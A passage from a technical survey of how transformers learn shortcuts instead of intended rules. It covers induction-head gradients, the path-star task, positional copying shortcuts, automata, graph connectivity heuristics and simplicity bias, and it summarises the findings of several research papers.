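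The theorem describes what happens to the induction head's gradient once the stored associations are in place. It uses two properties of the data:

- f_r is the share of predictions that start from a rare token, one so unusual that the model cannot have memorised a partner for it.
- f_v is the share of the remaining predictions, those from common tokens, in which the right answer differs from the token's usual partner. "Alan Baker" is an example.

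The result is

in-context gradient with stored associations ≈ [f_r + (1 − f_r) · f_v] × in-context gradient without them.

The factor in square brackets is the share of training predictions that the stored associations get wrong. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 such predictions, with f_r = 0.01 and f_v = 0.05. Then 100 predictions come from rare tokens and 9,900 from common ones, and 495 of those 9,900 have an unusual answer. The stored associations get 595 of the 10,000 predictions wrong, so about 6% of the gradient remains.

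| Rare tokens, f_r | Unusual partners, f_v | Share of the gradient that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 5.95% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 19% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 90% |

Small changes to very regular data can therefore have a large effect. In the second and third rows, giving 5% of the common tokens an unusual partner makes the remaining gradient almost six times as large, even though the model can still solve 94% of the predictions from memory. The formula also equals 1 − (1 − f_r)(1 − f_v), so rare tokens and unusual partners have the same effect on the total.

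The proof rests on a property of the cross-entropy loss. Its gradient towards the induction head has two parts, which the calculation multiplies token by token and adds up. One is the error, meaning the model's probability for a token minus the correct value, which is 1 for the right token and 0 for all others. The other is how much a stronger induction head would change the token's score. The stored associations affect only the error, and there are three cases:

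- The current token is rare, which happens in a share f_r of predictions. The weights contain no partner for it, so the error and the gradient stay the same.
- The current token is common and has its usual partner, a share of (1 − f_r)(1 − f_v). Memory gives the right token a probability close to 1. The error is almost zero, so the gradient nearly disappears.
- The current token is common but has a different partner, a share of (1 − f_r) · f_v. The right token has a very low probability with or without memory, so its error hardly changes. The usual partner now has a large error, but a stronger induction head would not change its score, because it does not appear in the context.

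Adding the shares of the first and third cases gives the factor.

The formula accounts for several of the earlier results. Having many rare classes increases f_r, and changing labels increase f_v. Musat and colleagues call f_v within-class variability, but it corresponds to the changing labels in the 2022 experiments, not to the variation between drawings, which instead makes the associations harder to store.

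### When the formula applies

The theorem is about a simplified model that has attention layers but no feed-forward layers, which make up a large part of ordinary transformers. Musat and colleagues argue that their general framework extends to feed-forward layers, but they prove the factor only for the simpler model. Its token embeddings are orthonormal, meaning that the vectors for different tokens are at right angles and have the same length, so learning about one token doesn't affect another. In real language models, related words often have similar vectors. The model also uses fixed matrices to determine what each head copies, whereas an ordinary transformer learns them.

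The data are also idealised, because each common token has exactly one usual partner and all of these pairs are interchangeable. Most words in real text have many likely successors, so f_v has no exact equivalent there. A reasonable substitute is the error rate of a predictor that uses only the query, but the theorem does not cover that case.

Three further conditions affect how far the numbers can be trusted.

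The approximation is accurate only when the stored associations are already strong. Its error is of order |V| · e^(−δ), where |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and δ is the score that memory adds to the usual partner. For a vocabulary of 50,000, this is about 2.3 at δ = 10, which is larger than the factor can be, and about 0.0001 at δ = 20. A second error, of order 1/|V|, is small for any large vocabulary.

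The formula assumes that the usual partner does not appear elsewhere in the context, but with few common tokens it often will. Musat and colleagues estimate that the resulting error is of order n · f_c/|V_c|, where n is the number of pairs in the context, f_c = 1 − f_r is the share of common tokens and |V_c| is the number of different common tokens. Their experiment used four pairs and 16 common tokens. If 99% of the tokens were common, the error would be of order 0.25, much larger than a predicted factor of 0.01. Their main training run used 90% rare tokens and no unusual partners, for which the formula predicts a factor of 0.9, so it is a weak test of the severe reductions in the upper rows of the table.

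The theorem also describes the population gradient, the average over all possible training data, whereas real training estimates the gradient from small batches. At a factor of 0.01, a batch of 256 predictions contains on average between two and three that memory does not solve, and about 8% of batches contain none. Reducing the gradient to 1% of its size also doesn't necessarily make training 100 times longer, because optimisers such as Adam, which are common for language models, adjust the size of each step to recent gradients. Musat and colleagues used plain gradient descent for this experiment.

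The factor is therefore more useful for comparing datasets than for predicting when an induction head will form. But it does imply that if memory is always right in the training data, so that f_r and f_v are both zero, the gradient towards the induction head nearly vanishes once the associations are strong enough, and more data of the same kind would not restore it.

### What burstiness adds

A separate theorem by Musat and colleagues covers burstiness. Let b be the number of times the relevant pair appears among the n pairs in the context. If n is much larger than b, then

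in-context gradient with b copies = b × in-context gradient with one copy × (1 + O(b/n)).

The last term means the relative error is of the order of b/n. Each copy of the relevant pair contributes equally to the gradient, and the contributions of the irrelevant pairs average to zero. The result isn't exactly proportional to b because all the pairs compete for the same attention. With three copies among 300 pairs, the correction is of the order of 1%. With three copies among eight, as in the 2022 experiments, b/n is 0.375 and the theorem gives only a rough idea of the effect.

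Multiplying the two results is a plausible guess that an experiment would have to confirm. For f_r = 0.01, f_v = 0 and b = 3, the product would leave 3% of the gradient instead of 1%. Musat and colleagues do not prove a joint theorem. Their burstiness theorem assumes that all tokens are rare, and they state in one sentence of its proof that the other factor would simply multiply the result. The two proofs also rely on different limits. The theorem about stored associations keeps the number of pairs fixed while the vocabulary grows, whereas the burstiness theorem lets the number of pairs grow. If the set of common tokens stays the same, a longer context makes it more likely that the usual partner appears somewhere in it, which the theorem about stored associations rules out.

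Burstiness also can't compensate for perfectly regular data. If the factor for stored associations is zero, three times that factor is zero as well.

### The path-star task

A shortcut that uses the context can also take over the training signal. The best-known example is the path-star task, which *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduced as a simple test of planning. A path-star graph has one start node with several separate arms of equal length. The prompt lists every link in the graph and names the start node and a target at the end of one arm. The model must write out the arm that leads to the target.

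In one such graph, the start is node 29, the target is node 2 and the correct arm is 29, 12, 6, 59, 2. Twelve arms leave the start, so the only difficult step is the first. The model can solve it by working backwards: 59 links to 2, 6 links to 59 and 12 links to 6, so the first step must be to 12.

Ordinary training makes this hard to learn. When the model predicts a token, it sees all the correct tokens before it (teacher forcing). Given 12, it can find 6 by looking for the link that starts with 12, and it can find 59 the same way. It can copy the start and the target from the prompt, where their positions are fixed. These simple lookups solve four of the five tokens. For the remaining one, the model guesses among the 12 arms, with 8.3% accuracy and a loss of ln 12, or about 2.48. Averaged over all five tokens, the loss is only about 0.5, so it looks as though the model has learned most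 of the task.

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) describes this as a shortcut that absorbs the supervision. Predicting the later tokens could have taught the model to follow several links in a row, but each of those tokens can be predicted with a single lookup. As with stored associations, predictions that the shortcut gets right no longer push the model towards the intended rule.

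But one token in five still requires the model to work backwards, a larger share than in most rows of the table above, so the size of the remaining signal does not explain why the models fail to learn this. Frydenlund trained eight-layer transformers on 100 million examples, and they did no better than guessing even on graphs with two arms and nine nodes. Predicting the one informative token requires the whole backward search at once, and nothing in the training data rewards the model for getting part of it right. Reddy's network, by contrast, could improve by first learning to pick any label from the context.

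Several small changes made the task learnable on small graphs:

- Frydenlund hid or replaced some of the correct tokens that the model sees during training. A single lookup then often fails, and the model has to follow several links.
- Choosing the target at random from anywhere on the arm made some of the searches short. If the target is node 6, the model has to go back only one link to find 12.
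- Training on arms of different lengths also provided short searches.

The last two changes leave the shortcut fully available, so blocking it is not essential. Frydenlund argues that all the successful changes break the search into smaller parts that the model can learn separately. Changes that did not do this mostly failed. In one set of runs, the model first had to write down the start and end nodes of each arm. It learned to list the right nodes but usually could not pair them up, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. This suggests that the hard part is following a chain of links rather than choosing between the arms.

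The evidence comes from very small models, and every method became less reliable with longer arms or more of them. Choosing the target at random worked in only 3 of 20 runs under conditions closer to those of the original experiment, with a fixed dataset and the question placed after the graph. Frydenlund also does not explain why breaking up the search is necessary.

Another approach is to change what the model predicts. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) added a training objective in which the model ranks future tokens by how soon they will appear. The model can't do this by looking up only the next link, because it has to anticipate tokens further along the path. On graphs with five arms of length five, only this method reached perfect test accuracy of the methods compared. Ordinary next-token training failed, as did a method that predicts several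 future tokens separately.

Researchers disagree about how much the task reveals about next-token prediction. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) attributes the failure to optimisation under that objective, since a transformer can learn the solution when it has to predict several tokens at once. Frydenlund's successful runs with masked tokens, random targets and varied lengths all kept next-token prediction, so the original data are at least as responsible for the failure as the objective. It is still unclear whether a shortcut, once learned, prevents the model from learning the intended rule, or whether the model only learns the shortcut because the training data offer no easier way to learn that rule.

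## Shortcuts based on position

If a model has learned where the answer usually appears in the context, it can copy the answer from that position without matching any tokens. It can learn this shortcut when its training data have a regular layout. Kawata and colleagues worked out how much the layout has to vary before a small transformer learns to match tokens instead.

### Copying from the middle

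In their copying task, a trigger token appears twice, and after the second appearance the model has to repeat the token that followed the first. Every training sequence has ℓ filler tokens before the first trigger and ℓ more between this answer token and the second trigger, which is at position T = 2ℓ + 3. The answer is therefore always at the middle position, (T + 1)/2.

The gap ℓ can differ from one sequence to the next, and the trigger is one of N_trg special tokens. Only a sequence with unequal gaps shows whether a model uses the shortcut. For example, with two fillers before the first trigger and eight after the answer, T is 13 and the answer is at position 4, but a model following the positional rule copies the filler at position 7.

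### What one training step learns

The theory covers a transformer with a single attention layer. The vector at each position has separate parts for the position number, the current token and the previous token. All weights start at zero, and training takes one large gradient step on the matrix that determines what the head copies, then one on the matrix that determines where it attends.

At the start, the model attends equally to all T positions. The answer always occurs somewhere in the context, so the step on the copying matrix makes the model favor the tokens it attends to. The step on the attention matrix then strengthens attention from the second trigger to the answer.

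This second gradient multiplies the features of the two positions. Suppose the gap is 3 and the trigger is a token w. The model is then at position 9 and reading w, while the answer is at position 5 and follows a w. A single sequence gives no sign of which features matter, so the step links all of them. Without the links that mix positions and tokens, the attention matrix is roughly

W ≈ (c/T) · (P + M),

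where c depends on the learning rates. P is the positional term, which directs attention from position T to position (T + 1)/2. (It also favors the next position, whose vector contains the answer as its previous token.) M is the induction term, which directs attention from w to any position that follows a w. The factor 1/T comes from the even attention at the start, which gives each position only a small share in a long sequence.

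With a single gap and a single trigger, the two terms are equally strong. When the gaps vary, the positional term splits into separate links. For example, sequences with a gap of 3 link position 9 to 5, and sequences with a gap of 4 link position 11 to 6. Each sequence strengthens only one of these positional links, but all sequences with the trigger w strengthen the same induction link.

More triggers have the opposite effect. Each trigger has its own induction link and appears in only 1/N_trg of the sequences, while the positional links are the same for all triggers. If q_ℓ is the share of training sequences with gap ℓ, and T(ℓ) = 2ℓ + 3, the strengths are proportional to

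strongest positional link: max over ℓ of q_ℓ / T(ℓ)

induction link for each trigger: (1/N_trg) · Σ q_ℓ / T(ℓ).

Stored associations hinder the learning of an induction head by reducing the error it could correct. By contrast, a positional shortcut and the induction rule don't weaken each other's gradients. Both grow in the same training step, and the stronger one determines where the model attends.

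### The max-sum ratio

Dividing the largest positional contribution by the sum of all of them gives a measure of how varied the gaps are. Since T(ℓ) grows roughly in proportion to ℓ, Kawata and colleagues use ℓ itself and define the max-sum ratio as

R = max(q_ℓ / ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ / ℓ).

If all sequences have the same gap, R is 1. If the gaps are uniform on 3 to 8, the factor q_ℓ = 1/6 cancels, and

R = (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8) = 0.333 / 1.218 ≈ 0.27.

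The strongest positional link is about N_trg · R times as strong as the induction link. With two triggers, the positional link is about twice as strong as the induction link when there is a single gap, but only about half as strong when the gaps are drawn uniformly from 3 to 8. With ten triggers and the same varied gaps, it would be almost three times as strong.

The main theorem of Kawata and colleagues gives two thresholds for the training data's ratio R, both of order 1/N_trg, where N_trg is the number of triggers. Below the lower threshold, the trained model gives the right answer for every combination of gaps that fits within the maximum length. Above the upper one, it fails on at least some sequences with unequal gaps. Doubling the number of triggers therefore roughly halves both thresholds.

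The theorem doesn't specify the constants, so we can't use it to determine whether a ratio of 0.27 is low enough for two triggers. It also doesn't give a failure rate. The proof shows failure on an unusual sequence in which every filler is the same token.

### Why longer gaps help more than a wider range

A short gap gives a strong positional link because 1/ℓ is large. That link stays dominant when longer gaps are added, since each adds little to the sum. Removing the shortest gaps makes the links more equal. Six equally likely gaps give a ratio of 0.41 if they run from 1 to 6, 0.27 from 3 to 8 and 0.20 from 10 to 15. With six gaps, the ratio can't fall below 1/6 however long they are, so lowering it further requires more distinct gaps. A single gap of any length gives a ratio of 1.

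The difference becomes very large with many triggers. If the ratio must be at most 1/N_trg and there are ten triggers, uniform gaps that start at 1 have to run up to 12,367, while gaps that start at 10 only have to run up to 26.

The compute needed for attention grows with the square of the sequence length, so Kawata and colleagues looked for the distribution with the lowest average ℓ² whose ratio is at most 1/N_trg. The solution uses only the gaps from 1 to N_trg, each with a probability proportional to its length. For four triggers, the gaps 1, 2, 3 and 4 have probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Each q_ℓ / ℓ is then 0.1, so the four positional links are equally strong and the ratio is 1/4. With fewer than four gaps, one of them would always contribute more than a quarter of the sum.

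| Gaps in training | Max-sum ratio | Average ℓ² |
|---|---|---|
| 3 only | 1.00 | 9 |
| 3 to 8, uniform | 0.27 | 33 |
| 1 to 31, uniform | 0.25 | 336 |
| 4 to 10, uniform | 0.23 | 53 |
| 1 to 4, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.25 | 10 |

This distribution is only a rough guide, because it assumes that the unknown constant in the threshold is 1 and minimises the computation per sequence, not the number of sequences that training needs. The proof of the theorem also assumes gaps of at least 4, so it doesn't cover the distribution that needs the least computation for four triggers.

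### What the experiments found

The one-layer model's trained attention matrix had the predicted structure. With two triggers and a fixed gap of 3, its strongest entry linked position 9 to position 5, and the induction links were comparatively weak. When gaps were drawn uniformly from 3 to 8, the positional links were weak and spread out, and the induction links dominated.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained this model on 8,192 sequences for each combination of a minimum and a maximum gap between 3 and 15. They tested it on 1,024 sequences of familiar lengths with the first trigger moved. For a given minimum, accuracy tended to rise with the maximum gap. With more triggers, the model needed a wider range of gaps to succeed.

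The theory predicts two characteristic errors. For example, a model trained on gaps from 3 to 8 could be given the 13-token test sequence with its answer at position 4.

- The midpoint error copies position 7, where the answer would be if the gaps were equal. It was most common when the training gaps covered a narrow range.
- The leftmost error copies position 5, where the answer was in the shortest training sequences, regardless of the length of the test sequence. It comes from a link between the trigger token itself and the usual answer positions, and it is most likely when there are few triggers.

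Both errors became rarer as the maximum gap increased. The measured rates are slightly too high because they include cases in which the wrong position happened to contain the right token.

Kawata and colleagues also trained a more standard transformer with three layers, feed-forward parts and separate query and key matrices. They trained all its weights at once, using the AdamW optimiser. More varied gaps again improved accuracy on unequal gaps and reduced both errors, but the transition was less sharp. In the theory, the large second step amplifies small differences between attention scores until the strongest link receives nearly all the attention. The transition may have been more gradual here because ordinary training takes many smaller steps.

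The three-layer experiment used only one trigger, so it did not test how the threshold depends on N_trg. Training also stopped once accuracy on ordinary sequences passed 90%, and longer training might have changed the balance between the two rules.

Two simplifications limit how far the theory applies to other transformers:

- The model has absolute positions, with a separate label for each place in the sequence. Many language models encode the distance between tokens instead. Such a model could still learn to copy from ℓ + 1 tokens back when the gap is fixed, but which shortcuts it would learn from varied gaps is an open question.
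- The embedding already contains the previous token. An ordinary transformer has to learn the head that supplies it, while the positional rule needs no such preparation. The theory may therefore underestimate how much variety an ordinary transformer needs. The three-layer model didn't have this advantage and still showed the transition.

### Position as a cue in language models

Small language models also copy by position when they finish a calculation. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) gave models school mathematics problems with worked solutions and let them write only the final answer. When Liu added a sentence stating a wrong answer to the end of the solution, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B repeated the wrong number 87% to 95% of the time.

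This copying can hide a model's ability to calculate. When Liu kept the correct intermediate steps but replaced the final number with a wrong one, the Qwen model was right on 7.6% of the problems. When Liu cut the solution off before the answer first appeared, the model was right on 39.9%, because it could sometimes do the remaining calculation itself.

The models responded to wording as well as position, and mostly copied the last number when the wording presented it as the answer. A bare number in the same place misled the Qwen model 45% of the time and the Llama model 26% of the time. Copying a final number presented as the answer is sensible in ordinary solutions, and becomes a shortcut only when that number is wrong.

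Other models were more selective. Gemma-2-2B copied the wrong number in 12% to 19% of the cases that allowed a fair test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in 9.5%, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in about 5% to 32%. Two larger models are too few to establish a trend with size, and all of these models are much smaller than the leading ones.

Language models can also use position to track which items belong together. Suppose a text says that Ann has the pie and Tim has the jam, and the model has to recall what Tim has. It could use the fact that Tim is in the second pair to retrieve that pair's item. Earlier research took this to be the usual mechanism. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) proposes two others, a lexical mechanism that finds the pair containing "Tim" and a reflexive one that points directly to "jam". The evidence for a purely positional mechanism weakens as the number of pairs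 grows.

### Shortcuts to automata

A shortcut can be a correct algorithm and still fail on unfamiliar inputs. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied how transformers simulate automata, simple machines that update an internal state after each input symbol. A parity counter, for example, has one state for an even number of ones so far and another for an odd number.

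Following the machine directly takes one step per symbol, but a transformer has far fewer layers than there are symbols in its input. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if the number of layers it needs grows more slowly than the length of the input. A shortcut in this sense can be exactly right.

"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" proves that every automaton with a finite number of states has a shortcut whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length. The shortcut combines neighbouring steps in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, so 100 steps take seven rounds. Some automata need even fewer layers. Parity needs only one, because attention can count the ones and the feed-forward part can convert the count into "even" or "odd".

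For each of the 19 automata tested, the best of 20 ordinary training runs produced a model that was more than 99% accurate on new sequences from the training distribution.

The parity models did worse when the proportion of ones changed, and their errors depended on the number of ones. This is consistent with a model that counts the ones and has learned whether a count is even or odd only for familiar counts. The training sequences had 100 symbols, each with a 50% chance of being a one, so only about one sequence in a thousand contained more than 65 ones. If so, the count is a cue in the sense used here, because its learned link to the answer fails outside the training range.

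Accuracy also fell on longer sequences. Randomly shifting the position labels during training helped but did not fully restore accuracy, so unfamiliar positions were only part of the problem. In these tests, accuracy remained perfect for a recurrent network and for a transformer that output each state before computing the next and attended mainly to recent tokens. Both are slower because their steps cannot run in parallel.

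Later research found that a heuristic can also be part of a learned algorithm. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to track the order of three or five objects through a series of rearrangements. Some models combined neighbouring rearrangements, as the 2022 theory describes. Others first computed whether the number of swaps was even or odd, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then identified the correct order among those that remained.

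Both methods were accurate at the training length of 100 steps. On longer sequences, the models that started with parity generally failed sooner. They still got the parity right at lengths where they got the order wrong, so the errors came from the calculation that followed the heuristic.

Which method a model used depended mainly on its type and starting weights, not its size, though the order of the training data could also change it. Li and colleagues could steer models toward either method by training them on another task first. Models that first learned to predict only parity went on to use the parity method, including pretrained models that would otherwise have used the other one. Models that first learned to predict the next symbol in artificial documents with recurring topics always used the other method, but training on random documents did not have this effect.

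### How training data decide between an algorithm and a heuristic

More varied data help the model learn the intended rule in the copying task, but in some tasks removing the hardest examples works better. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave transformers a table showing which nodes in a network are directly linked. The model had to predict whether any path connects each pair of nodes.

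A two-layer transformer trained on random graphs with 20 nodes was almost perfect on new random graphs. But it got almost no graphs entirely right when the nodes formed two separate chains of ten, or two separate groups in which every node was linked to all the others in its group. Adding layers did not help.

The failures are consistent with a heuristic that treats two nodes as connected if both have many links. The heuristic works for most random graphs, where nodes with many links usually belong to the same large component. In the graph with two groups, every node has nine links, but 100 of the 190 pairs are not connected.

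The model was large enough to solve the task. For a simplified transformer, Ye and colleagues proved that L layers can solve every graph in which the shortest path between any two connected nodes has at most 3ᴸ links. Each layer combines three copies of what the model has worked out so far, which triples the distance covered. Two layers can therefore cover nine links, the length of a ten-node chain.

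The weights of the simplified model split into an algorithmic part, which follows links from neighbour to neighbour, and a heuristic part, which uses the number of links at each node. Early in training both parts grow, because both help with easy pairs. After that, the outcome depends on the graphs:

- If two connected nodes are more than 3ᴸ links apart, the algorithmic part cannot find the path. Only the heuristic part can reduce the loss on that pair, so training strengthens it.
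- If a graph is disconnected, the heuristic part predicts connections that don't exist, so training weakens it.

Removing all graphs with distances beyond 3ᴸ therefore favors the algorithm. An ordinary two-layer transformer trained on the remaining graphs learned to solve the two chains and did better on the two fully linked groups. In the simplified model, a small share of graphs beyond the limit did no harm.

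Removing too much from the training data also hurts performance. A one-layer model, whose limit is three links, did best overall when its training graphs included distances of three. When they stopped at two, it did not generalise to longer chains.

The proofs assume random graphs and nonnegative weights, so the support for ordinary transformers comes from the experiments. The remedy also requires knowing how many steps each example takes and how many the model can perform. Both are easy to calculate for these graphs, but most natural text has no comparable measure.

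## How the simplicity of a cue affects what is learned

In the graph task of Ye and colleagues, counting a node's links was easier to learn than following paths, and transformers relied on it although it is sometimes wrong even on random graphs. Reliance on a simple cue is usually explained by simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to settle on simple functions when several fit the data. That can explain the use of a cue that is right on every training example, but counting links leaves errors that the intended rule would remove. Stronger forms of the bias, in which networks can settle on a simple function that fits somewhat less well, could explain this case.

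### Two measures of simplicity

Sensitivity measures how often a small change to the input changes the output. For a function f of n bits,

I[f] = Σ Pr[f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped)],

where x is a random input and the sum runs over all n bits. The result lies between 0 and n.

| Rule | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Always give the same answer | 0 |
| Copy the bit at a fixed position | 1 |
| Take the majority of three bits | 1.5 |
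| Use a two-bit address to look up one of four bits | 2 |
| A typical random function of 10 bits | 5 |
| Parity of 10 bits (is the number of ones odd?) | 10 |

The lookup rule is a very small model of reading a context. Each of the four stored bits affects the output only when the address selects it, so together they add 4 × 1/4 to the sensitivity. Flipping either of the two address bits selects a different stored bit, whose value differs half the time, so the address bits add 2 × 1/2, for a total of 2. A preference for low sensitivity would therefore favor copying from a fixed position over looking up the right item, but the two rules differ much less in sensitivity from each other than either does from parity.

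The description length of a rule is the number of bits needed to write it down in some code. Rules with the same average sensitivity can have very different description lengths. For example, a rule that computes the parity of 9 out of 18 bits has a sensitivity of 9. If the code already has a word for parity, 16 bits are enough to specify which of the 48,620 possible sets of nine bits the rule uses. A random function of 18 bits also has an average sensitivity of 9, but takes 262,144 bits to write down.

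Researchers have used many other definitions of simplicity, such as the number of straight pieces in the boundary between two classes. Paren (2026) avoids choosing among them in *Sometimes less is more* by describing a feature by its availability, which is how easily a network learns it, and its predictivity, which is the share of examples on which it gives the right label. The strength scores in *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* also rank features by what a trained model uses, without defining simplicity.

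Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that a network may rely entirely on the simplest feature even when it is less predictive than a more complex one, which can reduce accuracy. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on functions of bits, and found that the transformers tended to learn less sensitive functions. Hahn and Rofin (2024) gave a theoretical reason in *Why Are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* A transformer can compute a highly sensitive function of a long input only if its weights have very precise values, which training seldom produces.

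### When a longer rule is worth its cost

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The description contains a rule and whatever extra information the rule leaves open:

total bits = L + N · b.

Here L is the description length of the rule, N is the number of training examples, and b is the average of −log₂ p(y | x), the bits still needed to specify each label.

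Suppose a cue predicts a yes-or-no label correctly 90% of the time, and its rule takes 20 bits to describe. If the model gives the cue's answer a probability of 0.9, each label takes an average of about 0.469 bits to encode. A rule that uses the context takes 200 bits to describe but is always right, so its labels need no further bits. For 100 examples, the rule and labels together take 67 bits with the cue and 200 with the context rule. For 1,000 examples, the totals are 489 and 200. The context rule gives the shorter total after about 384 examples, when the 0.469 bits it saves per label add up to the 180 extra bits needed to describe it.

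In general, the switch comes at

N = (L_context − L_cue) / (b_cue − b_context).

The table keeps the same two rule costs and changes only the accuracy of the cue.

| Accuracy of the cue | Bits left per example | Examples before the context rule is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.81 | 222 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 384 |
| 99% | 0.081 | 2,228 |
| 99.9% | 0.011 | 15,779 |
| 100% | 0 | never |

The account is about the number of distinct examples. A separate Bayesian trade-off between loss and complexity applies to the number of training steps.

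To apply the formula to real networks, Marty and colleagues had to estimate L for each rule. They trained networks on more and more examples and recorded the loss on examples each network had not yet seen. They then added up, over all examples, the amount by which the loss exceeded its final value. For instance, if the loss falls in a straight line from 1 bit to 0 over the first 400 examples, the estimate of L is 200 bits. By this measure, a simple rule is one that the network learns from few examples.

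The researchers tested the predictions on images of handwritten digits, where the network had to decide whether a digit was at least five. In one setting, the digit's shape always gave the right label and its color did so 75% of the time. Networks trained on few images relied on color, and those trained on more relied on shape, as the theory predicts.

In a second setting, more data had the opposite effect. The digit's shape gave the right label for only 85% of the images, while color and a watermark at the edge of the image together determined it exactly. Color had opposite meanings in the two halves of the data, so it was useless without the watermark, which showed which half an image came from. Using the watermark required memorising 100 patterns. The networks relied most on shape with a medium amount of data. With more, they switched to color and the watermark, which would fail on images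 from any new source.

The predicted and observed switching points were close to equal across many such settings, with a correlation of 0.976. The switch came earlier when the color cue was less reliable and later when the set of watermarks was larger. The main discrepancy was that the networks switched gradually, probably because they could combine features near the switching point, while the theory compares only rules that use separate features.

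This strongly supports the predicted order, but in a narrow setting. The networks were small multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have no attention, and they classified single images. The difficulty of each rule was estimated by training the same kind of network on one feature at a time. The theory therefore predicts which feature a network will rely on from how quickly it can learn each one alone, but does not show that a universal measure of simplicity decides the outcome.

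Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining lets a model learn complex rules with fewer additional bits, because the weights already contain part of them. In the example above, a pretrained model that can already copy from its context might need only 30 more bits to apply this ability to a new task. It would then switch after about 22 examples instead of 384. But pretraining can also reduce the bits needed to learn cues, and the experiments did not include pretrained models.

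### Transformers and noisy inputs

In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested the bias in transformers. They trained the models on strings of bits in which each bit had been flipped with probability p, with labels that came from the original bits. They then tested on clean inputs whether the models had learned the true rule.

Noise in the inputs favors simpler rules. For a random function of many bits, flipping one bit changes the output 50% of the time. For the best possible predictor on noisy inputs, a flip changes the output only about 43% of the time at noise level p = 0.1, 34% at p = 0.2 and 24% at p = 0.3.

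For some functions, such as parity and the majority of an odd number of bits, the true rule is also the best rule for noisy inputs. Transformers performed well on these functions. On majorities of three or five bits, the median of 300 transformers was more accurate at modest noise levels than the best of 300 LSTMs.

Transformers did much worse on 3,200 randomly chosen functions, each depending on a few of ten bits. They came close to the best possible accuracy on new noisy inputs, with little overfitting, but they learned the true function only when its sensitivity and its accuracy on noisy data were about the same as those of the best predictor for noisy inputs. Testing on held-out data with the same noise would not have revealed the failure to learn the true function.

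Simplicity bias only partly explains this result, because minimising the loss also favors the simpler rule when that rule has the lower error on noisy data. Peters and colleagues therefore looked for a function for which the two rules had almost equal errors. In their chosen "trap", the label is 1 if exactly three or four of eight relevant bits are ones, and p is 0.2. The best rule for noisy inputs also gives the label 1 when there are two ones. It is right on 62.4% of noisy inputs, compared with 62.0% for the true rule, but its sensitivity is lower, at 2.6 instead of 3.5.

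The transformers moved towards the simpler rule. When the researchers added a term to the loss that rewarded sensitivity, some transformers learned the true rule instead. This is good evidence that the preference for low sensitivity had kept them from learning it. The term worked only within a narrow range of strengths, and it mostly failed on another function for which the simpler rule was much more accurate on noisy data. The LSTMs also failed to learn the true rule, but they did so by memorising the training examples.

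These transformers read their whole input but did not have to infer from it which rule to apply, because the rule was the same in every sequence and had to be stored in the weights. The experiments therefore show that the models favor some stored rules over others, but not that they favor stored knowledge over the context.

### Several easy cues against one reliable feature

Paren varied predictivity and difficulty separately. Each feature is the parity of half the bits in a block, and the network has to learn which half. Larger blocks make a feature harder to learn, and random errors make it less predictive. Paren compared MLPs with small GPT-style transformers in more than 50,000 training runs.

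One experiment combined two features. The first used a block of 8 bits and was right 85% of the time. The second used 6 to 12 bits and was right 50% to 100% of the time. With at least 80,000 training examples, both types of network always learned to use the more predictive feature, even when the other was simpler.

A harder test combined one perfect feature with five weak cues, each right 60% of the time. If the cues' errors are independent, a majority vote of all five is right about 68% of the time, so a network that uses only these cues would be much more accurate if it learned to use the perfect feature. Paren trained the networks for 100,000 steps.

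With 8,000 examples, both types reached about 99.9% accuracy in training but struggled to use the perfect feature once its block had ten or more bits. The networks had memorised the examples instead of learning the rule that would have worked on new ones. When the weak cues were as easy as possible, with two-bit blocks, the networks failed only when the perfect feature's block had 14 or more bits, so easier cues did not always do more damage.

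Training on fresh examples at every step made memorisation impossible. This improved the MLPs, but the transformers often got worse and never learned the perfect feature in its most complex forms. Overall, transformers were better than MLPs at ignoring noise but worse at learning complex features.

The comparison between the two types is rough, since the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings. Comparing the transformers with each other is more informative. The table shows their training and test accuracy on a single parity feature with a block of 18 bits and no errors. In the last two columns, the number of steps grew with the dataset, so that each example appeared about 320 times.

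| Training examples | Training, 10,000 steps | Test, 10,000 steps | Training, scaled steps | Test, scaled steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

After 10,000 training steps, the transformer did worse with 80,000 examples than with 8,000, because it had not yet fit even the training data. After 100,000 steps with 80,000 examples, it solved the task perfectly. Under the description-length account, more data should favor the complex rule because training is assumed to find the shortest description. This prediction holds only if training lasts long enough to find that rule. Paren suspects that varied data slow the search for the relevant bits by making the gradients noisier, but did not test this.

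### How an easy cue gets ahead during training

The description-length account does not explain how gradient descent arrives at the simpler rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) explain this in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* for a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small batch of examples.

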